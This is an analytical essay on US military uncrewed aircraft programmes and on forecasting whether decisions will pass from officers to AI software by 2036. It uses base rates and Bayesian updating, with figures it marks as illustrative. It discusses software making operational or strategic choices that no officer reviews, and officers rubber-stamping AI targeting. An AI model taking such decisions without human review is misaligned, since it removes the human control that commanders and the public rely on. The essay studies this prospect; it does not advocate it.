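Turner and Wickert blame the Navy's culture. They reject two other explanations, that the technology was not ready and that nobody had planned the move from research to purchase, because the X-47B had worked and the 2011 plan had approval and money behind it. Following the political scientist James Q. Wilson, they argue that organisations welcome inventions that help with their existing work and resist those that change it. For example, many navies before the Second World War used aircraft mainly as scouts for battleships. Fighter pilots likewise benefit from a tanker, but a strike drone might replace some of them.

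Congress's behaviour supports this view. It offered more than twice what the Navy requested for 2016, plus X-47B money the Navy did not want, so a shortage of funds cannot be the whole explanation. Kathleen Hicks, who was then overseeing how well the Pentagon's investments matched its strategy, was surprised that strong advocates of uncrewed aircraft retreated from the original plan. But Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the decision may have been the wisest one available.

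Turner and Wickert's argument is weakest in its claim that the technology was "proven and mature". That was true of carrier landings, but a Navy expert at the Pentagon told Aerospace America that strike missions would need extensive advances in autonomous flight and machine learning. USNI Blog's *UCLASS* (2016), which supported the tanker, described the software as somewhere between crawling and walking and predicted that the legal and diplomatic problems of autonomous strikes would be even harder.

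"We don't have enough money", a senior defence official said in Breaking Defense's *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget* (2016). The official wanted stealth aircraft on carriers by the early 2020s and thought the only way to get them that soon was to buy F-35Cs, which were already in production.

The tanker itself saved less than it appears from the headline figures. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) reports that the Navy had planned to spend over $3 billion on UCLASS through 2022 and by then planned to spend over $2 billion on the tanker through 2021. The tanker's yearly figures total $2.16 billion, without 2022. If the tanker cost as much in 2022 as in 2021, that year would account for roughly half of the apparent saving. The tanker program could also use $434 million that Congress had already provided for 2016, according to USNI News.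 The larger saving came from not building a stealthy strike aircraft, which would probably have cost well over $3 billion.

The Navy also needed tankers. It was short of fighters, yet its Super Hornets were doing most of the carriers' refuelling. An uncrewed tanker would free them for combat and let them fly farther.

The MQ-25 tanker might not be able to fly close enough to China to give carrier fighters the range they need. Aerospace America gives the Chinese DF-21D anti-ship missile a range of about 1,150 miles. Without refuelling, a Super Hornet can fight about 580 miles from its carrier and an F-35C about 690. Fighters from a carrier outside the missile's range would therefore need tankers to reach the Chinese coast, but FlightGlobal reports that the MQ-25 would be less stealthy than earlier plans, so it would have to keep away from Chinese air defences. The X-47B had a total range of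 about 2,400 miles, or less than 1,200 miles each way with some fuel in reserve, so it too could barely have reached the coast from that distance without refuelling. Supporters hoped for a successor that could fight about 1,700 miles from its carrier.

Money and the shortage of tankers probably explain the timing of the 2016 decision. Culture better explains why the Navy had been reducing the strike role since 2012, and why it put crewed fighters first when money was short. The limits of the software made the move away from strike easier to defend, although the Navy stopped before testing how severe they were.

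### The MQ-25 in late 2026

The tanker is now in production but well behind schedule. In 2016 the Navy hoped to have it on carriers in 2023 or 2024. The first MQ-25A flew in April 2026, and the Pentagon approved production in May. In September the Navy signed a $562 million contract for three aircraft and early parts for three more, according to Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). The Navy expects the first deliveries in 2029, about 16 years after the X-47B's first carrier landing. The full plan is for 76 aircraft, including nine for development and testing.

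In October, Boeing moved the second MQ-25A airframe to Illinois for final assembly (Satam, 2026, *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*). The aircraft's tests in precision landing and carrier airspace were still to come (Shephard, *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*). In November, Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send it to a carrier and considering wider roles for it (Aviation Week, *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*).

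GAO puts the delay to the MQ-25's initial operational capability at two and a half years. Programme officials attributed the delay to trouble building the first test aircraft, including wire testing and vibration monitoring, and to problems qualifying parts. Late integration of the ground-control software raised costs, and a machinists' strike will probably delay the test aircraft by another seven months. The programme reported $193.6 million in software costs, or 1.17% of the total, which implies about $16.5 billion overall. Most of these problems could also have occurred with a crewed aircraft.

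### Other programmes

Several smaller projects pursued parts of the same goal. LOCAAS, the Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, was an expendable munition that would search an area and choose its own targets. The Navy's LOCUST launched small drones from tubes in quick succession so they could fly as a group. In DARPA's Gremlins project, a transport aircraft would catch drones in flight for reuse. In DARPA's LongShot project, a crewed aircraft launches a drone that fires its own air-to-air missiles.

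The UCLASS figure in the table comes from Military & Aerospace Electronics (2016) and covers only the programme's last two budgets.

| Programme | Dates | Money | Autonomy sought | Technical result | Outcome and reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-UCAS | 2003–2006 | Lost more than $1 billion in a 2004 cut | Armed jets cooperating deep in enemy territory | Simulated attack by two X-45As | Cancelled; the services went on to different aircraft |
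| X-47B | 2007–2015 | More than $1.4 billion | Carrier launch, landing and refuelling | Achieved all three | Demonstration that led to UCLASS |
| UCLASS | 2011–2016 | $817 million for 2015 and 2016 | Surveillance and strike from a carrier | Preliminary designs | Became a tanker; too little money and too few fighters |
| LOCAAS | 1990s to mid-2000s | Research only | Searching for and selecting targets | Prototypes flew and recognised targets | Never reached production |
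| LOCUST | From 2015 | Research only | Flying as a swarm | About 30 drones launched in 2016 | No fleet followed |
| Gremlins | 2015–2021 | Research only | Flying in groups and returning to a transport aircraft | One drone caught in flight | No fleet followed |
| Skyborg | From 2019 | Research only | One core program for many drones | Flew on two types | Work passed to CCA |
| XQ-58 Valkyrie | First flight 2019 | Research at first | Cheap jet that could carry mission software | AI software flew it for three hours | Marines chose a version, due in 2029 |
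| LongShot | From 2021 | Research only | Air combat after launch from another aircraft | Still in development | Undecided |

### The base rate

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that ended a given way. Here, a program succeeds if a combat-ready squadron can fight with the aircraft. The X-47B and UCLASS count as one case because the X-47B led directly to UCLASS. The outcomes of the Valkyrie and LongShot are undecided, so they do not count yet.

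That leaves six cases. J-UCAS, LOCAAS, LOCUST and Gremlins ended without a fielded system. UCLASS and Skyborg were redirected, UCLASS into a tanker and Skyborg into CCA. The success rate is zero out of six, but nobody should conclude from six cases that success is impossible. A standard correction is

*estimated chance of success = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

where *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of cases. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and follows from treating every success rate as equally likely before looking at the cases. With no successes in six cases, the estimate is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. The formula also gives a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, if the cases are independent.

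| Treatment of UCLASS and Skyborg | Successes and cases | Estimate | 95% range | Estimate if CCA counts as a success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 of 6 | 12.5% | 0.4% to 41% | 22% | 3% to 53% |
| Half a success each | 1 of 6 | 25% | 4% to 58% | 33% | 9% to 65% |
| Left out | 0 of 4 | 17% | 0.5% to 52% | 29% | 4% to 64% |

The ranges are too wide for the table to rule out much. The table is hard to reconcile with the view that such programmes usually succeed, but a true success rate of one in three would fit every row.

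CCA should count as a success only when a squadron is ready to fight with it, because orders can run far ahead of deliveries, as Replicator's did. It should not count as a failure yet either, because its deadline has not arrived. Treating it as undecided for now leaves the estimates in the third column unchanged.

The production contract still matters for forecasting CCA, because none of the six earlier programmes reached one for a combat aircraft. CCA's remaining risks are late software, small budgets and slow factories. The record of other aircraft already in production is a better guide to those risks than J-UCAS.

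### Which cases belong in the count

The estimate can change a great deal without any new evidence. If we split J-UCAS and UCLASS into their stages and counted three more failures, we would have no successes in nine attempts, and the estimate would fall to 9%. If we instead removed LOCUST and Gremlins, as demonstrations that came with no promise of a fleet, and also left out the redirected programmes, only J-UCAS and LOCAAS would remain. The estimate would then be 25%, nearly all of it due to the imaginary success in the formula.

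The most important omissions from the six cases are Predator and Reaper, which both became armed aircraft in regular service. Adding them as successes would raise the estimate to 30%. They are left out because people flew them remotely and chose their targets, so they provide little evidence about whether the Pentagon can field an aircraft with mission autonomy. They do show that the Pentagon can overcome a service's reluctance. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, recalled that he could not understand why it was so hard to persuade Air Force leaders that these aircraft were part of the service's future. A war and direct pressure from Gates got more of them into use.

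The public list also leaves out secret programmes. The official who explained the end of UCLASS said that some of the Pentagon's work on uncrewed systems would not be visible in the budget. If any of that work succeeded, the public list makes the record look worse than it is.

The formula also wrongly assumes that the cases are independent. A project that fails the squadron test can still make a later success more likely by passing on people, software and equipment. While officials argued over the UCLASS aircraft, the Navy kept working on its control system and on changes to the carriers, and the tanker program later used both. Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman all worked on UCLASS designs, and the Air Force later hired all four to design CCA. The idea of a fighter pilot directing drones was also circulating before CCA. Around 2016 the Navy's director of air warfare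 imagined one F-35 pilot with three uncrewed wingmen covering a front 100 miles wide.

Most experimental projects in the Pentagon fail to get past the experimental stage, whether or not they involve autonomy. Hicks and Sherman report that of the first 23 projects field-tested in a Pentagon programme for joint experiments, nine (39%) proved mature enough to pass to the services. Passing to a service is much easier than reaching a combat-ready squadron. Autonomy therefore explains only part of a low success rate for autonomous aircraft.

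### Autonomy, budgets and missions

J-UCAS and UCLASS ended more because of budgets and changes of mission than because of failures in autonomy. The test aircraft mostly worked as designed. J-UCAS ended when the Air Force's and Navy's needs diverged, and UCLASS ended when the Navy chose to prioritise crewed fighters and a tanker. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the Navy's uncrewed boats and submarines. After several decades of research, few projects had led to procurement programmes. GAO blames turnover among leaders, budgets that favoured traditional ships and aircraft, and requirements that officials fixed too early.

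LOCAAS may be an exception. Its main attraction was that software would choose targets, which is also the function commanders have most reason to distrust. Its prototypes could recognise targets in tests, but that is much easier than telling an enemy vehicle from a civilian one in war.

Officials may also record a failure of autonomy as a budget problem. Immature software takes longer to develop and costs more, so a service with a fixed budget may choose a mission that requires less autonomy. In 2005 a Pentagon roadmap projected that uncrewed aircraft would progress quickly from remote control to coordinated groups like J-UCAS. Turner and Wickert's revised version, a decade later, allowed up to another two decades for fully autonomous strike. Nobody had yet shown that software could handle an attack. A tanker, by contrast, has to fly to a given point, hold steady while another aircraft takes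 fuel, and land. The X-47B had already shown that software could handle the landing.

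## Whether missed purchases are evidence against autonomy moving upward

The Pentagon has often failed to field the uncrewed combat aircraft it set out to build, and Replicator's shortfall extends that record. A sceptic can turn it into an argument against upward creep:

1. Replicator promised thousands of autonomous machines in two years, and the Pentagon had received only hundreds two months before the deadline.
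2. Many of the causes, including late budgets, slow testing, missing doctrine and a lack of trust, are not peculiar to drones and would slow any military use of AI.
3. Software that made operational or strategic decisions would have to get past the same obstacles, and the armed forces would have little experience of autonomous machines to build on.
4. Upward creep is therefore less likely, or further off, than the forecast implies.

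Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, comes closest to holding all of these views. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with officials, companies and Ukrainian soldiers. He sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight kinds, from technical problems to human approval, and concludes that they "generalize" to other military AI. He does not expect commanders to lose their authority over the use of force in the near future, but he makes no claim about the long run. He warns that carelessly handing commanders' responsibilities to machines would make war more likely.

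Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a general version of the second premise in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect "the speed of human and organizational change" to limit its effects on society more than the models' abilities will. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, applies much the same idea to the Air Force. The paper expects integrating AI to be a harder test for the service than inventing it.

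### How far a missed target should move the forecast

To test the argument, we need a forecast that could turn out wrong. Let "creep" mean that by 2036 American headquarters regularly carry out campaign-level choices that software made and no officer seriously examined. Suppose someone gave this a 40% chance before looking at either programme. This and the other probabilities in this example are illustrative.

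The rule for updating a forecast is

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the forecast is true, divided by how probable it is if the forecast is false. A 40% chance corresponds to odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67.

Suppose Replicator had a 70% chance of missing its target if autonomy is going to creep upward, and an 85% chance if it isn't. The first figure is lower because a military heading toward more autonomy would presumably be somewhat better at absorbing autonomous machines. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or 0.82, which lowers the odds of creep from 0.67 to 0.55 and the forecast from 40% to about 35%.

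The drop is small because a miss was likely either way. None of the six earlier programmes with a known outcome put an autonomous combat aircraft into a squadron, and Greenwalt's estimates implied that a normal purchase would take more than eight years. If we keep the 70%, the miss cannot push the forecast below 32%, even if Replicator was certain to fail in a world without creep. To halve the forecast, a sceptic would have to believe that, if the Pentagon was heading for creep, it had at least a 62% chance of meeting Replicator's deadline. Very few people who had watched the Pentagon buy things would have given it that chance in 2023.

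Missed purchases could even be evidence that autonomy will move upward, because officials who are eager to delegate may also set unrealistic deadlines. If a miss were 90% likely when autonomy is going to move upward and 85% likely otherwise, a miss would raise the forecast slightly, to 41%.

A sceptic who counts Replicator's missed purchases as evidence against autonomy creep should also count the fact that CCA reached production on schedule. Suppose this had a 50% chance if creep is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.67, which raises the forecast from 35% to about 48%, above where it began. But CCA has only met its production date, and a late or empty squadron would reverse some of that increase.

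Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, once we know whether creep is coming, one programme's success or failure tells us nothing more about the other's. That is doubtful, because both needed money from the same Congress and both bought from Anduril. Replicator's miss should therefore lower our expectations of CCA, and lower them more if creep is coming, since the miss would be more surprising in that case. If CCA's chance of success fell from 50% to 36% with creep and from 30% to 27% without it, the second ratio would shrink to 1.33 and the forecast would end at 42%.

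Both results might also have the same cause: the services deliver what they want and neglect the rest. The Air Force wanted CCA, while the services resented paying for Replicator. If the services would behave this way equally whether or not creep is coming, the two results together have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the forecast at 40%.

| Assumption | Forecast, starting from 40% |
|---|---|
| Only Replicator's miss counts | 35% |
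| Both results count and are independent | 48% |
| Both results count, but the programmes shared some causes | 42% |
| The services' own preferences explain both results | 40% |

The starting probability affects the final one much more than the choice of row does. If both results are counted as independent, someone who started at 10% would end at 13% and someone who started at 70% would end at 76%, so they would disagree about as much as before.

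### Why the shortfall should count for something

The second premise holds up well for causes unrelated to manufacturing. Steckler describes a warship captain who was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen in 2024 and put off installing an AI-based software update, unsure about using the system in combat. The update already existed and needed no production line, but the crew lacked the training and doctrine that would have given the captain a reason to trust it. The Army took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test, which is at least a hint that changing how a headquarters plans a war might also take a long time.

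Testing may be harder at the higher levels. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Testers could fly the helicopter repeatedly, but nobody can rerun a campaign to learn whether attacking the ports before the airfields would have ended it sooner.

Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' research papers. Planning a campaign is also open-ended, and planners get far less feedback than researchers do. If officers cannot tell good advice from bad, they have a sound reason to keep making the decision themselves.

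The third premise also has some merit. Some of the pressure to delegate comes from having more machines than people can supervise, as the fan-out formula predicts. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (November 2023), Bajak raised the possibility that the initiative would hurry officials into deciding what lethal autonomous weapons may do. With only hundreds of machines, mostly under a soldier's control, commanders have had less need to make that decision. Fewer officers have watched the software work, so fewer would be ready to trust it with a larger role.

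Inexperience can cause accidents as well as delays. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* predicts that many of the Pentagon's projects will never be finished, or will reach units that rarely use them. It also warns that "over-eager adoption" by people who do not understand how the systems fail could escalate a conflict by accident. A staff that has never seen planning software make a bad mistake may take longer to adopt it and then be slow to question it.

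Institutional inertia can prolong the use of a new method as well as delay its adoption. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing drone. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could, and some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, partly because it promoted officers who reported success and gave junior leaders few ways to complain. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the idea, concludes that the military resists new methods and then clings to them once it has adopted them. The habits that delay planning software could therefore also keep it in use after officers had privately stopped believing in it.

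### Why factories and funding are a poor guide

The number of systems delivered does not show who may make which decisions, and a headquarters can use planning software whether or not any aircraft arrive. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. Commanders remained responsible for the strikes, so this was advice rather than autonomy moving upward, but it did not depend on Replicator's production lines.

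The sceptic's second premise is therefore only partly true. The table lists obstacles that Steckler describes for drones and their likely effect on headquarters software. Steckler agrees that software-only tools are simpler to build and spread.

| Obstacle | Effect on drones | Effect on headquarters software |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and factories | Shortages of motors, batteries and chips made outside China | Little, though the software needs data centres |
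| Computing power | Image recognition is about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Little, because the program can run on large computers elsewhere |
| Testing | Long and costly field trials | Cheaper, but realistic tests of a whole war are hard to design |
| Doctrine and training | Units received machines without guidance on using them | Much the same |
| Trust | Units left machines behind | Much the same, and perhaps greater for bigger decisions |
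| Permission to use force | Someone must clear each attack | Light while the software only advises |

The constraints in the top two rows did much to limit Replicator's numbers and the autonomy of its cheaper machines, but they hardly apply to a headquarters. The doctrine and trust constraints do apply, but a delivery count is a poor measure of them because a factory can ship a drone before anyone has written doctrine for it.

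Governments can also choose to remove some of these obstacles. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry's article in War on the Rocks. It did not add matching staff or facilities to evaluate their models. A year earlier it had ordered a cut of nearly 74% in the staff of its weapons-testing office. The Pentagon has been making tests easier to skip, which weakens the sceptic's argument that slow testing will hold back planning software.

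We can combine the two cases by splitting the original 40% into, say, 15 points for creep that grows out of large numbers of machines and 25 points for creep that arrives through headquarters software. Replicator's chance of missing its target would be lower in the first case, say 45%, because that kind of creep needs the machines. In the second case it would be 85%, the same as with no creep at all. The weighted average of the two is the 70% used earlier.

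| | Before the miss | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Creep through large numbers of machines | 15% | 9% |
| Creep through headquarters software | 25% | 27% |
| No creep by 2036 | 60% | 65% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The missed purchases reduce the part of the forecast that depends on drones by more than a third and slightly raise the other part. The sceptic therefore has a fair argument against the view that fleets will grow until people can no longer handle them, but someone who worries mainly about software in the command post has little reason to change their mind.

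### Delay and prevention

Even where autonomy would move upward through the machines themselves, a shortage of them may only delay it. The Drone Dominance program has already received far more drones than Replicator had, though they are simpler.

A delay matters more to a short-range forecast than to a long-range one. If creep had a 5% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. A two-year pause at the start would reduce that to 34%. Over thirty years, the same pause would reduce the chance only from 79% to 76%. Replicator's missed deadline therefore gives some support to the claim that creep won't arrive by 2036, but almost none to the claim that it never will.

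Two years of disappointing peacetime purchases are also very weak evidence about what would happen in a major war. Steckler expects that an all-out war with an equal opponent would quickly remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles, while shortages of batteries, rare earths and older types of chip would last. The obstacles most likely to go also hold back headquarters software, so in a war with China the Pentagon might give software more authority over planning well before it had enough drones. The forecast of runaway escalation matters most in that kind of war.

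### Other countries

Several causes of Replicator's shortfall are specific to the United States. The country restricts Chinese parts in its weapons, and by Steckler's comparison its factory workers earn about ten times as much as Ukraine's. Ukraine has cut the time needed to test and approve a new uncrewed system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. China has the parts, and its companies hold more than 80% of the world market for commercial drones. A country without America's supply problems could field machines much sooner, and if it also delegated more decisions to them, the United States might feel pressure to do the same.

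Ukraine is a better test of whether having more machines leads to more delegation, because it did get the machines. It uses about 9,000 drones a day. Some can now recognise targets or finish an attack after losing their radio link, and one company sells guidance modules for $300 each. Yet Steckler reports that every uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Large numbers have brought more tactical autonomy without removing the operator. This is evidence against a simple version of the forecast, in which bigger fleets displace people, and it is stronger evidence than an American failure to buy the fleet. It does not show how Ukrainian headquarters use planning software.

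Foreign wingman programmes have a mixed record of keeping to schedule. Boeing planned to fly Australia's Ghost Bat in 2020 but first flew it in February 2021, and the Australian government did not commit to its first operational aircraft until December 2025. Turkey's Kızılelma first flew in December 2022, ahead of the 2023 date its maker had given, although an early first flight does not guarantee early entry into service. Both fired missiles before any American CCA did. China has displayed several designs at air shows and parades but publishes no schedule to compare them with. This is too little evidence to show that such programmes usually run late or that the United States is unusually slow. The dates also do not show which decisions the aircraft are allowed to make.

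### Observations that would tell us more

A useful indicator would be common if autonomy were going to move upward and rare if it were not. Delivery counts do not meet this standard. The next table lists four alternatives, with illustrative chances of seeing each by the end of 2031, and shows how each alone would change a 40% forecast.

| Observation | Chance if creep is coming | Chance if it is not | Forecast if we see it | Forecast if we do not |
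|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher operator ratios in realistic exercises | 60% | 45% | 47% | 33% |
| Approval rules that drop senior review of autonomous attack weapons | 50% | 25% | 57% | 31% |
| Officers approve plans much faster and miss planted errors | 45% | 15% | 67% | 30% |
| Software may assign targets across a theatre without an officer's approval | 40% | 5% | 84% | 30% |

If one pilot directed eight CCA through an exercise with jamming and an unscripted opponent, we would learn that the software could do more between orders. Those added functions might all be tactical. The result would be evidence of autonomy moving upward only if the commanders above the pilot also began accepting plans they had no time to check. The exercise would also need to report wrong decisions. Autonomous Warfare Command would be an obvious place to run such exercises.

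**Approval rules.** The Pentagon's overdue revision of its directive on autonomous weapons will be the first test. If the new text let a service field an autonomous attack weapon without the senior officials' signatures, it would show that leaders wanted to delegate more, regardless of production. A new definition alone would be harder to interpret. The Pentagon could move weapons out of the "autonomous" category without changing what they do. It could also bring planning software under review for the first time, which would be evidence against autonomy moving upward. Even much looser rules for weapons would mainly affect tactical decisions.

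Steckler cited a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official as saying that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. If 50 officers each spent eight hours a day checking these targets, they would have 24 minutes for each one at 1,000 a day and less than five minutes at 5,000. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war, so they may not have needed to check most of the candidates that closely. But critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may be moving faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026).

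Speed alone would not prove them right, and neither would a low rejection rate, since officers should accept good advice. Exercise planners could settle this by planting known errors, such as a school listed as a barracks, or a plan that used up a month's missiles in a week. Officers who caught most of the errors would still be exercising judgement, but if they approved nearly all of them, the software would be making the decision in practice. If the approved errors were in the campaign plan, that would show it was happening at the operational level.

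Software that matches 200 targets already approved by officers to the nearest available aircraft is solving a scheduling problem, but software that may divert aircraft from striking airfields in the north to striking ports in the south is choosing between parts of a campaign. If software assigning targets across a theatre could give such orders, and they took effect without an officer's approval, it would be making an operational decision. This would be strong evidence that autonomy is moving upward because it is close to the forecast outcome itself, but for the same reason it would come too late to give much warning. If no software had this authority by the end of 2031, the forecast would fall to 30%, a bigger drop than Replicator's missed deadline justified.

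All four stop short of the strategic level. There, we would have to watch for changes in who may order retaliation, such as standing permission to respond to an attack that only sensors had reported. If Congress dropped the ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions from the draft 2027 defence act, it might only mean that members thought existing policy was enough. A Pentagon request for an exception to the ban would be much stronger evidence that autonomy was moving upward.
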